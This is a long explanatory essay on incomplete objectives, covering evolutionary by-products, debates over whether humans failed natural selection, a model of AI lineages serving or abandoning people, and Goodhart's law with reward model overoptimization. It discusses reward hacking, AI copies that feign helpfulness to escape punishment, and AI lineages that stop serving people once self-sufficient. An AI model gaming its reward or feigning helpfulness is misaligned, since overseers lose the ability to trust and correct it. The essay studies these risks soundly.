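If the government charges the factory 4 for every unit, the next unit costs q + 4, and the factory stops at 6. Its objective still gives the river no weight. Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, proposed charges of this kind in 1920. They correct for the omission by changing the factory's costs from outside, whereas the theorems on incomplete objectives concern an agent whose incentives nobody adjusts.

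The charge has to be roughly right, though. If the government overestimated the damage and charged 8, the factory would make only 2 units and V would be 10, the same as with no charge. Closing the factory would reduce V to zero.

### Theorems, songs and the next word

Much of what people value about human life may itself be a by-product. Natural selection presumably did not favour our ancestors for proving theorems. It may have favoured curiosity, a liking for patterns and a wish for admiration, all of which also happen to produce mathematicians. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker compared music to cheesecake, which people invented to please tastes that evolved for other reasons. Others think that music and art helped our ancestors to attract mates, which would make them more than by-products. (Whether a trait with a new use has a new biological function is a further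 dispute.)

Mathematics has also had useful effects that mathematicians did not seek. Greek geometers studied ellipses about 1,800 years before Johannes Kepler found that planets move in them. G. H. Hardy, a number theorist, wrote with some pride in 1940 that his work had no practical use, but by the late 1970s number theory was the basis of a new method of encryption. These examples show that curiosity can be useful, but not how often, because they are famous successes and nobody keeps a record of the theorems that were never used.

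Science has a more dependable arrangement. A scientist may work mainly for reputation, but colleagues can give credit only for results that survive their checks. Fabricating data is an easier way to gain reputation, just as a hole in the flower is an easier way to reach nectar. Colleagues should expect more fabrication in fields where they rarely repeat experiments.

Language models are a recent case in which the goal is known exactly, because engineers wrote it down. In the first stage of training, the objective is usually to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. The loss for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The formula has no term for arithmetic, but being able to add lowers the loss, so training favours changes that make the model better at adding. For example, if the text contains "48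 + 76 =" and the model gives equal probability to 64 numbers, one of which is 124, its loss is 6 bits. A model that can add gives 124 a probability near 1, and its loss is almost zero.

In 2019 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-2, which they had trained only to predict text from the web, could answer questions about a passage and translate a little French. The following year Brown and colleagues tested its much larger successor, GPT-3. After seeing a few examples, it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in their test, about 80 percent of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. These abilities were not part of the training objective, but the engineers hoped for them and chose that objective partly because they expected it to produce them.

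A language model's ability to add is dependable to the extent that no simpler method predicts the text as well. Short sums are common enough online for a model to memorize some of them, but most long sums are new to it, which may be one reason accuracy declines with length. Truthfulness is less dependable because people write many false things, and repeating a popular myth is often the best prediction of what comes next. Lin, Hilton and Evans found in 2021 that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful on questions that invite common misconceptions. Developers have since added further training to counter this, which changes the objective.

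### Help for those who help

Selection among AI systems could also favour those that serve people, even if none of them values people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) works out when this would happen. As in the earlier study of mixed behaviour under changing rewards, the model follows the growth of whole lineages, which here are families of AI copies that share parameters and infrastructure.

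In each cycle of training and release, a copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans or spends everything on making more copies. With probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared software hits all the copies at once, and they then need repair. People repair a copy that served them with probability s, and a copy that didn't with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also be able to repair itself. Let a be its own repair capacity divided by that of humans. If people offer repairs but no other reward, and s is more than 1/2, the lineage that grows fastest is one in which the share of serving copies is

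f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of service as insurance. The rest of the expression is what a copy can get without providing the service, either because people repair it by mistake or because the lineage repairs itself.

Suppose shocks come in 2 percent of cycles and service uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, a fifth of the copies serve. If people target correctly 90 percent of the time, the share falls to about 8 percent, and at 85 percent accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect targeting, the share falls to zero once a lineage's own repair capacity is about a fifth of the human capacity.

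If people repair AI copies at random, selection does not favour copies that serve people, no matter how much AI depends on people. A healthier human population can do more repairs, but these benefit every lineage, including those that contributed nothing, while only the copies that serve people bear the burden of doing so. Similarly, if bees visited full and empty flowers equally often, they would exert no selection pressure on flowers to make nectar.

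People can get more service by rewarding it in ordinary times as well. At 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's normal yield is enough to make full service the fastest-growing policy. But someone has to check which copies deserve the reward. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit, people who leave the checking to others do better. Lo and Zhao find that selection among humans would then eliminate the checkers.

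Punishment has a different weakness. In one example, people cut the reproduction of copies they judge unhelpful, and they judge wrongly 10 percent of the time. A 30 percent cut makes real service the most successful policy. A 90 percent cut favours copies that put a little extra effort into looking helpful without being so, because honest copies are still punished by mistake and the imitators are not. These imitators benefit in the same way as an orchid that attracts pollinators without providing nectar.

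Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and the exact values deserve little weight. The model assumes rather than derives that self-serving AI harms people and that the harm grows with the number of such AIs. Even the insurance term p/c depends on how long a cycle lasts. The conclusion that service must be targeted is more robust, since it requires only that service has a cost and that competitors can share its general benefits.

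### When one partner can do without the other

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that bees pollinate flowers and still doubt that people could hold a similar place in a superintelligence's plans. A far more capable agent can look for a more efficient way to get what it wants, and it may find one that no bee or bird could. People kept horses for thousands of years because they needed things pulled. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920, and about 3 million by 1960. The number fell because tractors and lorries did the work for less, not because people disliked horses.

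Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the more capable side gains by concentrating on what it does best. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, gives a capable AI some reason to trade with people. It does not ensure that the weaker side earns enough to live on. For example, the work of farm horses eventually stopped covering the cost of their hay.

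Some partnerships in nature also survive large differences in power. In Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among herds of grazing gelada monkeys and mostly leave the infants alone, though they would be easy prey. Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught a rodent in 67 percent of attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25 percent elsewhere. A wolf that attacked an infant would probably lose access to the herd. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria. They have since lost most of their genes or transferred them to the cell's nucleus, and neither partner can now live without the other.

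These cases are counterexamples to the claim that a stronger agent must end the arrangement. They do not show that a stronger agent would keep an arrangement it could replace, since a wolf cannot build a rodent trap and a cell cannot design a substitute for its mitochondria. People can design substitutes, and they have protected honeybees, which are still hard to replace, but given up most of their working horses.

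Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages that cannot repair themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero. As people become fewer, repairs fail, the next shocks shrink the AI population, and the human population recovers. This happens even if no copy values human survival. But if lineages can put resources into self-repair, and a unit of resources protects them more that way than through serving people, the fastest-growing lineage stops serving people entirely. In simulations where lineages could already repair themselves well enough to grow without people, the outcome depended on the timing of the shocks. From identical starting conditions, the human population reached lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs.

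## Whether humans failed natural selection's test

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, and many of them use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares cite contraception as evidence that people never took on natural selection's goal, while others cite the size of the population as evidence that humans succeeded by selection's standard. Both arguments assume that selection had something like a goal against which to compare the result. Philosophers of biology have argued about such goals for half a century, mostly using hearts and frogs as examples.

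### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but nearly everyone would say it is for pumping. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright offered a general rule to explain why. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), critics attacked the rule because it was meant to cover far more than biology. In a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices a leak in a hose of chlorine gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so Wright's rule implies that releasing gas is its function, which nobody would say.

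Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by tying function to natural selection. Neander defines an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the organ. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes her definition. This selected-effect account leaves room for malfunction, since a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping if earlier hearts spread because they pumped. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight.

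Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, and one can see this without knowing evolutionary history. William Harvey described the heart's function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published. But the account also allows odd-sounding functions, such as a part's contribution to a disease. And if a heart with a hole in its inner wall can't circulate enough blood, the account implies that it lacks the function, not that it malfunctions.

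*Teleological Explanation* notes that Cummins later raised a problem for the selected-effect account as well. Selection mostly acts on hearts that all pump, favoring those that pump better. The fact that a heart pumps therefore doesn't explain why one kind of heart replaced another. Defenders can answer that selection still removes new mutations that stop a heart from pumping, so pumping helps to explain why hearts persist.

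Whether humans can have failed natural selection's test depends on which of the two accounts of function we adopt. If functions depend on which capacity a biologist chooses to analyse, there was no test for people to fail. The charge of failure requires something like the selected-effect account, on which there is a historical fact about which effects of human drives led selection to favour those drives.

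### Selection of, and selection for

Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to illustrate the difference between selecting objects and selecting for a property, in a 1984 passage that *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When somebody shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the lowest level. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy has selected green balls, but it has not selected them for being green. A small red ball would also fall to the bottom, and a large green one would stay near the top.

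Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection for a trait as occurring when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait as occurring when the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. In real organisms, two traits often occur together because the same genes affect both, and *From Toys to Games* points out that perhaps only one of them helps the organisms survive and reproduce.

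The heart's thump, like the green colour, is a by-product. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists too readily invented purposes for such by-products, which they compared to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. In 1982, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for a feature that is now useful in a way for which it was not originally selected. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship displays or kept animals warm, and only later because they helped with flight.

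If a liking for theorems is a by-product, then selection neither succeeded nor failed in producing mathematicians. Sexual desire, by contrast, exists partly because of its effect on reproduction.

### Small dark thing, fly or food

Sober's distinction rules out some descriptions of what selection favoured, but several can remain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated the difficulty with a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. He supposes for simplicity that all such things were flies where frogs evolved, and that flies were food. If the frog now snaps at an airgun pellet, it has made a mistake if its detector is for finding flies or food, but the detector has worked perfectly if it is for finding small, dark, moving things.

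Asking what caused the detector to spread does not settle the question. The frog's eye responded to a small dark shape, the tongue brought in a fly, and the fly fed the frog. Each step helped the frog's ancestors reproduce, so none is a by-product like the thump.

Neander thinks the frog's visual system represents a small dark thing, because it has never been sensitive to nutritional value and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no visual error, but a frog with a damaged thalamus that snaps at its own limbs does. Other philosophers, including Millikan, start from the benefit to the frog and conclude that the visual system represents food. Bergman (2024) thinks some indeterminacy about what is represented is acceptable and tries to work out how much.

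These philosophers ask what the frog's brain represents, which is a narrower question than what selection favoured. But human drives belong to the same kind of chain. The taste for sweetness spread because sweet fruit nourished people, which helped them have children. It is equally true that selection favoured our ancestors for eating fruit, for having children and for spreading genes. The claim that people have abandoned selection's goal refers to the end of this chain, spreading genes, while the claim that they still pursue it refers to an earlier link.

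Sucralose and contraception show which link in the chain people respond to, just as the pellet does for the frog, but not which link was the real goal, because all the links were present in the history. A person has to choose a link to say what selection "wanted", and whether humans failed its test largely depends on that choice.

### A target or a measure

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness should not be treated as the target of selection. He imagines breeding peppered moths to make them paler. One gene has a light version and a dark version, and 100 moths carry 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. He breeds all 36 moths that have two light copies, three-quarters of the 48 that have one of each, and half of the 16 that have two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation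 starts with 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing these counts by the original ones gives a fitness of 45 for the light version and 32.5 for the dark.

Sotala was breeding the moths for paleness, so it would be strange to say he was breeding them for fitness. The two numbers measure how strongly he favoured paleness, and the arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports him. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can measure the intensity of selection, so biologists could state the basic theory without mentioning fitness. Philosophers also disagree about whether fitness causes anything. Matthen and Ariew (2002) describe the standard view, that differences in organisms' overall competitive advantage cause evolutionary change, but argue that the fitness in biologists' equations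 is a statistical summary.

A critic replying to Sotala's post accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. A breeder can choose a colour at random and then decide which moths reproduce, but in industrial England, soot and birds determined which colour survived. Dark moths became common when the soot came and rare again when it cleared, and in both periods the moths that spread were those that survived and reproduced better. The critic therefore thinks survival and reproduction are closer to what selection favours than either colour is. This seems right, because the same explanation covers both changes, whereas a list of favoured colours would need a new entry for each.

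But at every step selection favours only an advantage over rivals, which can leave a whole species less fertile. Sotala takes an example from a biology textbook in which bushes compete for light. Some evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Once every plant has a trunk, all of them grow wood with energy that used to go into fruit, and each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

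Some bacterial populations cycle between strains. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills the rest. Every survivor is then immune, so making the poison wastes energy, and strains that make only the antidote take over. Later the antidote is a waste too, and once the bacteria have lost it, a strain that makes both can spread again. In 2022 Joshua Christie and colleagues argued that such cases are common enough to undermine selected-effect functions in general. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is smaller if most populations settle into a stable state.

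Sotala thinks the changing demands on organisms make evolution a poor model for an AI trained on one fixed task. His critic answers that the Go program AlphaGo also faces changing demands, since a tactic that beats weak opponents stops working once they learn to counter it. Sotala replies that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, while the bacteria are rewarded for opposite traits at different times. But one could equally say that the bacteria are always rewarded for outbreeding their neighbours. Sotala and his critic disagree about which link in the causal chain to name as the thing rewarded, much as Fodor's critics disagreed about the frog.

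### Traits, molecules and thought experiments

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares judge humans against something natural selection never favoured, the copying of genes as such. They write that people care about friendship, love and children, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, then ask, "But genes, specifically?" The essay replies that selection spreads heritable traits, whatever material carries them. If it favoured the largest number of DNA molecules, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of the genome, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nucleus. Wanting to pass on one's traits is therefore close to wanting what selection favours.

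In one thought experiment, Soares asks whether people would stop loving their children if the children moved into computers and no longer had genomes. They would not, but continuing to love them might not depart from natural selection's goal if the children's traits were still inherited.

His other examples still hold. Suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you cared only about fitness, you would accept at once, whether "genes" means molecules or traits. Or suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of scenery with a calculation that did everything the enjoyment originally did for your ancestors, only better. Most people would refuse without first estimating how the choice would affect their number of grandchildren.

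The essay adds that most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, and that this makes humans "(somewhat)" aligned with selection. But other people's children would satisfy that wish as well as one's own. Selection within a species favours one family's genetic variants over another's, and a general wish for humanity to continue does not help one family's variants spread more than another's.

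### Counting people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species, regardless of its members' motives. He estimates that humans exceed a typical ape species on this measure by more than four orders of magnitude. Conservation estimates put the number of chimpanzees at about 170,000 to 300,000, so there are between 28,000 and 49,000 people for each chimpanzee. Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to destroy the drive to reproduce, archaeologists should find the ruins of intelligent species that died out because they stopped having children, and they have found none.

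The missing ruins are weak evidence, because only one species is known to have built cities, and nobody would be here to study that case if it had gone badly early on. Cannell mentions this selection effect himself.

Commenters object that evolution favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole species suffers, rather than large populations. Their example is a gene A that gives its carriers an advantage over other members of the species but makes everybody reproduce less. Let p be the share of the species that carries A. Suppose an animal without A leaves 1.2 − 0.4p offspring, where 1 is enough to replace it, and a carrier leaves 5 percent more. While A is rare, the species grows by about 20 percent a generation. A spreads because carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, but once every animal has it, each leaves only 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 offspring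 and the species shrinks by 16 percent a generation.

Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, so populations ruined by such genes disappear and others replace them. The commenters reply that this force is real but far weaker than selection within a species. They also accuse him of picking an extreme result and then declaring that it had been the goal of the search all along. That complaint is fair, but it also applies to the claim that humans failed. Relative frequency cannot show whether a species succeeded or failed, because the shares of all the variants of a gene always add up to 100 percent and one variant gains only what others lose. Anyone who says that humans as a species failed must be using some other measure.

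The choice of population matters too. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which by some measures make up much more of life than people do. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 70 billion for bacteria and 450 billion for plants. Livestock, at 0.1 billion, also outweigh people, though mainly because people breed them.

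### Fewer births

The human population is still growing, but more slowly. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility in 2024 at about 2.25 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1960s. A population needs roughly 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. The UN expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024. If that rate continued without migration, every 100 people in one generation would be followed by about 36 in the next and 13 in the one after.

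Yudkowsky has described modern contraception as one of the technologies that, all at once, broke the link between human drives and fitness. Sotala disputes this account because people limited their families long before the pill. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood* on South American foragers. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Farmers, whose children could soon work, had larger families. On Sotala's reading, people evolved to weigh children against other things they want, and they still do, but modern conditions favour small families. He adds that in one 2022 survey, only 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted them (though some of the other 78 percent may have been undecided).

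This is good evidence against the idea that sex alone used to produce large families, but weaker evidence that small families today help people leave descendants, as they could among foragers. A forager who can carry only one small child may raise more surviving children by abandoning a newborn than by trying to keep both.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested in 2012 whether small families still have this effect. They followed about 14,000 people born in the Swedish city of Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, together with their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but this success did not lead to more descendants. People who had fewer children also had fewer grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Sotala can accept this result because he claims only that the desires have stayed the same, not their consequences. But in Sweden, at least,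 weighing children against other goods no longer helped people leave more descendants, the way it may have in the forest.

Sperm donation is an even clearer test, because it offers a man children whom somebody else will raise. In Britain, one donor's sperm can go to as many as ten families. Yet the British regulator registers only several hundred new sperm donors a year, in a country with more than ten million men of eligible age, and clinics import much of the sperm they use. Low numbers don't prove low interest, since clinics are selective. Allan Pacey and colleagues reported in 2023 that of 11,712 men who applied to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States, fewer than 4 percent had samples released for use. But more than half of the applicants withdrew or stopped turning up before giving a sample, and most men never apply. In 2023, a Dutch court banned Jonathan Meijer from donating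 again after he had fathered at least 550 children. If men generally sought to maximise their fitness, many others would be doing the same.

### Whether selection is catching up

People who want more children tend to have more, so if the desire is partly heritable, selection should now be strengthening it. Joseph Lee Rodgers and colleagues studied Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959 and reported in 2001 that genes had a moderate influence on how many children people had and a stronger influence on the age at which they first tried to have a child, which is closer to measuring desire. Some of the same genetic differences affected both.

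Selection of this kind is slow. Breeders estimate the change in one generation as

R = h²S

where S is how far the average parent, counted once for each child, differs from the population average, and h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such parents want 0.4 more children than average and that h² is 0.25. The next generation would then want 0.1 more children, and it would take ten generations, or about 300 years, to add one child to the desired family. World fertility fell by nearly three births in about 60 years.

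Measured changes in the genome are also small. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues examined nearly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Genetic variants associated with staying longer in education were becoming rarer, because carriers had fewer children and had them later. A combined score for these variants fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. This shows that selection continues in a rich country with contraception, but it concerns education and the timing of births. Testing whether a desire for children is spreading would require identifying variants linked to that desire and tracking them over several generations.

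Upbringing can spread high fertility faster than genes can. The Amish of North America, who have large families and keep most of their children in the community, grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that UN forecasts leave out the tendency of children from large families to have large families themselves, and that the world's population will therefore be larger than expected. The tendency is real, but so far it has not been strong enough to stop fertility from falling, and some children leave the groups they grow up in. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is right to claim only that the decline is not certain to continue.

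### One record, several verdicts

| Standard | What the evidence shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Each person leaves as many descendants as possible | No: few men donate sperm, and small families in Uppsala left fewer descendants | Little doubt remains |
| Most people want children and raise some | Broadly yes, though families are small and childlessness is rising in many countries | Final family sizes of people now in their twenties and thirties |
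| The species has multiplied so far | Yes, compared with other apes | Agreement on what to compare people with |
| The species will keep its numbers | Unknown | Whether fertility recovers, through genes or culture, before numbers fall very far |
| Variants that strengthen the desire for children are spreading | Likely in theory, but not shown directly | Following such variants across generations |

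A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* takes a middle position, arguing that people have babies at a rate far better than chance but far worse than the optimum, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation.

Soares thinks the first line of the table, that people do not maximise their fitness, should be uncontroversial. His separate and more controversial claim is that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He expects small mismatches to grow when an agent can optimise freely. The human record does not establish this second claim, because the answer again depends on the standard. An AI that treated human welfare as people have treated fitness so far might produce a great deal of it for a long time as a by-product of pursuing other goals, and then less as it found better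 ways to achieve them.

In his reply to the critic, Sotala accepts that a trained goal may diverge from its purpose in a new setting. But because people still want most of what their ancestors wanted, he rejects the stronger conclusion that we should expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable.

Cannell acknowledges a limit to his more hopeful reading. The human population reflects the choices of billions of people, and those who want several children offset those who want none. A single AI that suddenly took over the world would be more like one medieval person who gained magical powers and remade everything to suit himself. Cannell estimated a 50 to 90 percent chance that this person's world would still do reasonably well by evolution's measure, and conceded that the same odds for AI would mean a high risk of disaster.

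## Whether stronger optimisation widens the gap

Soares's expectation that small mismatches will grow came true in the town budget. The program's first moves helped the town, and its later ones undid that benefit. But people often choose by imperfect measures and mostly gain from it. An employer who interviews fifty applicants can expect to hire someone better than if she had interviewed only five, even though interviews are unreliable. The kind of errors a measure makes largely determines which pattern is typical.

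### Four ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). British officials had relied on a stable relation between interest rates and money supply growth, but it broke down in the early 1970s when they tried to use it. The more familiar version, about measures that become targets, comes from work on accountability and audit by Keith Hoskin and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in the 1990s.

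The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. In the 1970s he warned that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. His law describes how people respond to being measured. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

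David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind such failures in 2018. A basketball coach could run into all of them.

- Regressional: the coach picks players by height. Height helps, but it is only loosely tied to skill, so the tallest recruit will usually play less well than his height suggests.
- Extremal: the link between proxy and goal changes at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
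- Causal: the coach notices that good players own expensive shoes and buys some for the whole team. Nobody improves, because keen players both practise more and spend more. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains, intervening on a proxy may do nothing for a goal it merely accompanies.
- Adversarial: players learn that the coach is measuring height and put lifts in their shoes.

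*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because the coach can expect less of a very tall recruit than the recruit's height suggests. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because everything the coach has seen so far supports the rule that taller is better.

### Normal errors and heavy tails

Suppose each candidate has a true value V, which is measured with an error X to give a score U = V + X. Let V and X be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate who scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because V and X have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

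Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the error has a variance of 3, a score of 4 implies a true value of only 1. The buyer is disappointed, but a higher score still means a better candidate, however strong the selection.

The result changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws and exceeds 6 about once in a billion. For a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, doubling an already large value makes it only about eight times rarer. The last column of the table uses this t distribution for the error, with the same variance of 3 as the column before, so only the shape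 differs.

| Score | True value, normal error (variance 1) | True value, normal error (variance 3) | True value, heavy-tailed error (variance 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |

When the error has heavy tails, the expected true value peaks at about 1, near a score of 3, and then falls back towards zero, the average for all candidates. A score of 20 is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an exceptional candidate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this happens whenever the error is independent of the true value and has sufficiently heavier tails. If the error's tails are light enough and candidates can be arbitrarily good, the expected true value rises without limit as the score threshold rises.

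*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds only a very weak effect when errors are normal, but a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of outcomes. Optimisation stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail, becomes useless as the error's tail gets heavier, and finally becomes harmful, meaning that further selection lowers the expected value of the goal.

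Selection is "harmful" here if it does worse on average than choosing at random. This can't happen while the measure's error is independent of the value, because a better candidate then always has at least as good a chance of clearing any threshold. Choosing among those who clear it can still be a waste of effort. Selection can do worse than random only if the measure's errors are connected with what it leaves out, as they were in the town, where every unit of money that raised the program's score came from the libraries or the parks.

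Errors that depend on the true value can also spoil selection, even without heavy tails. In a case adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the measure has a normal error with a variance of 4 for candidates whose true value is within 1 of the average, and is exact for all others. The measure is unbiased for every candidate, but nearly all the very high scores go to near-average candidates with large positive errors, so the expected true value of the high scorers rarely exceeds 1.

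Kwa and colleagues also show that penalising a language model's KL divergence from an earlier version of itself can fail to help when errors in the score have heavy tails. Suppose that once in every 10,000 answers the model produces a response whose score is about a million too high, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by 100. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, the divergence is only about 0.003, compared with 5.9 for always picking the best of 1,000 answers, so the penalty does little to discourage a change that makes the average score meaningless.

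Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks that learn to score answers from comparisons made by people or by other AI systems. For one model, scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never have written it. This is fair evidence of light tails in those models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. They doubt that the errors are independent of value, and they note that other sources of reward, such as profits from trading shares, have heavy tails. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid an enormous loss.

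### Proxies that cannot go wrong

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how an agent optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if one policy, or way of behaving, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a difference in the number of counted rooms cleaned.

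This safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. Another cleans only the attic, every day, and gets 1 for both, so it scores higher on the proxy despite its lower true value.

The main theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. It considers policies that assign fixed probabilities to the actions in each state, and applies to any set of these policies that contains an open set. This means that the set includes some policy whose probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy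 the same score. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums rise in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy increases one and decreases the other, and an open set is wide enough to include the changed policy.

The set of all such policies and the set of policies within a given distance of the proxy's optimum each contain an open set, so considering only agents that already do well on the proxy doesn't help. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. The proof fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, because any reward must then rise, fall or stay level along that line, which leaves nothing between full agreement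 and hackability.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. A robot that fully maximised the two-room proxy would clean both rooms every day. This would have a true value of at least 2, which is better than either of the policies that made the proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard for unhackability clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. Under their definition, a dishwashing robot's proxy is faulty if it fails to reward a solution to climate change, even though the robot would never find one. They also report an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

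*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that an agent with a perfect reward can still prefer the worse of two policies if it plans with a mistaken model of how the world responds to its actions. Even limiting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee in general that it avoids this problem, but the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan and still avoid a relaxed version of it.

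### The curves of 2022

Neither kind of theorem predicts how much harm a given amount of optimisation will do. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured it. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

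They optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

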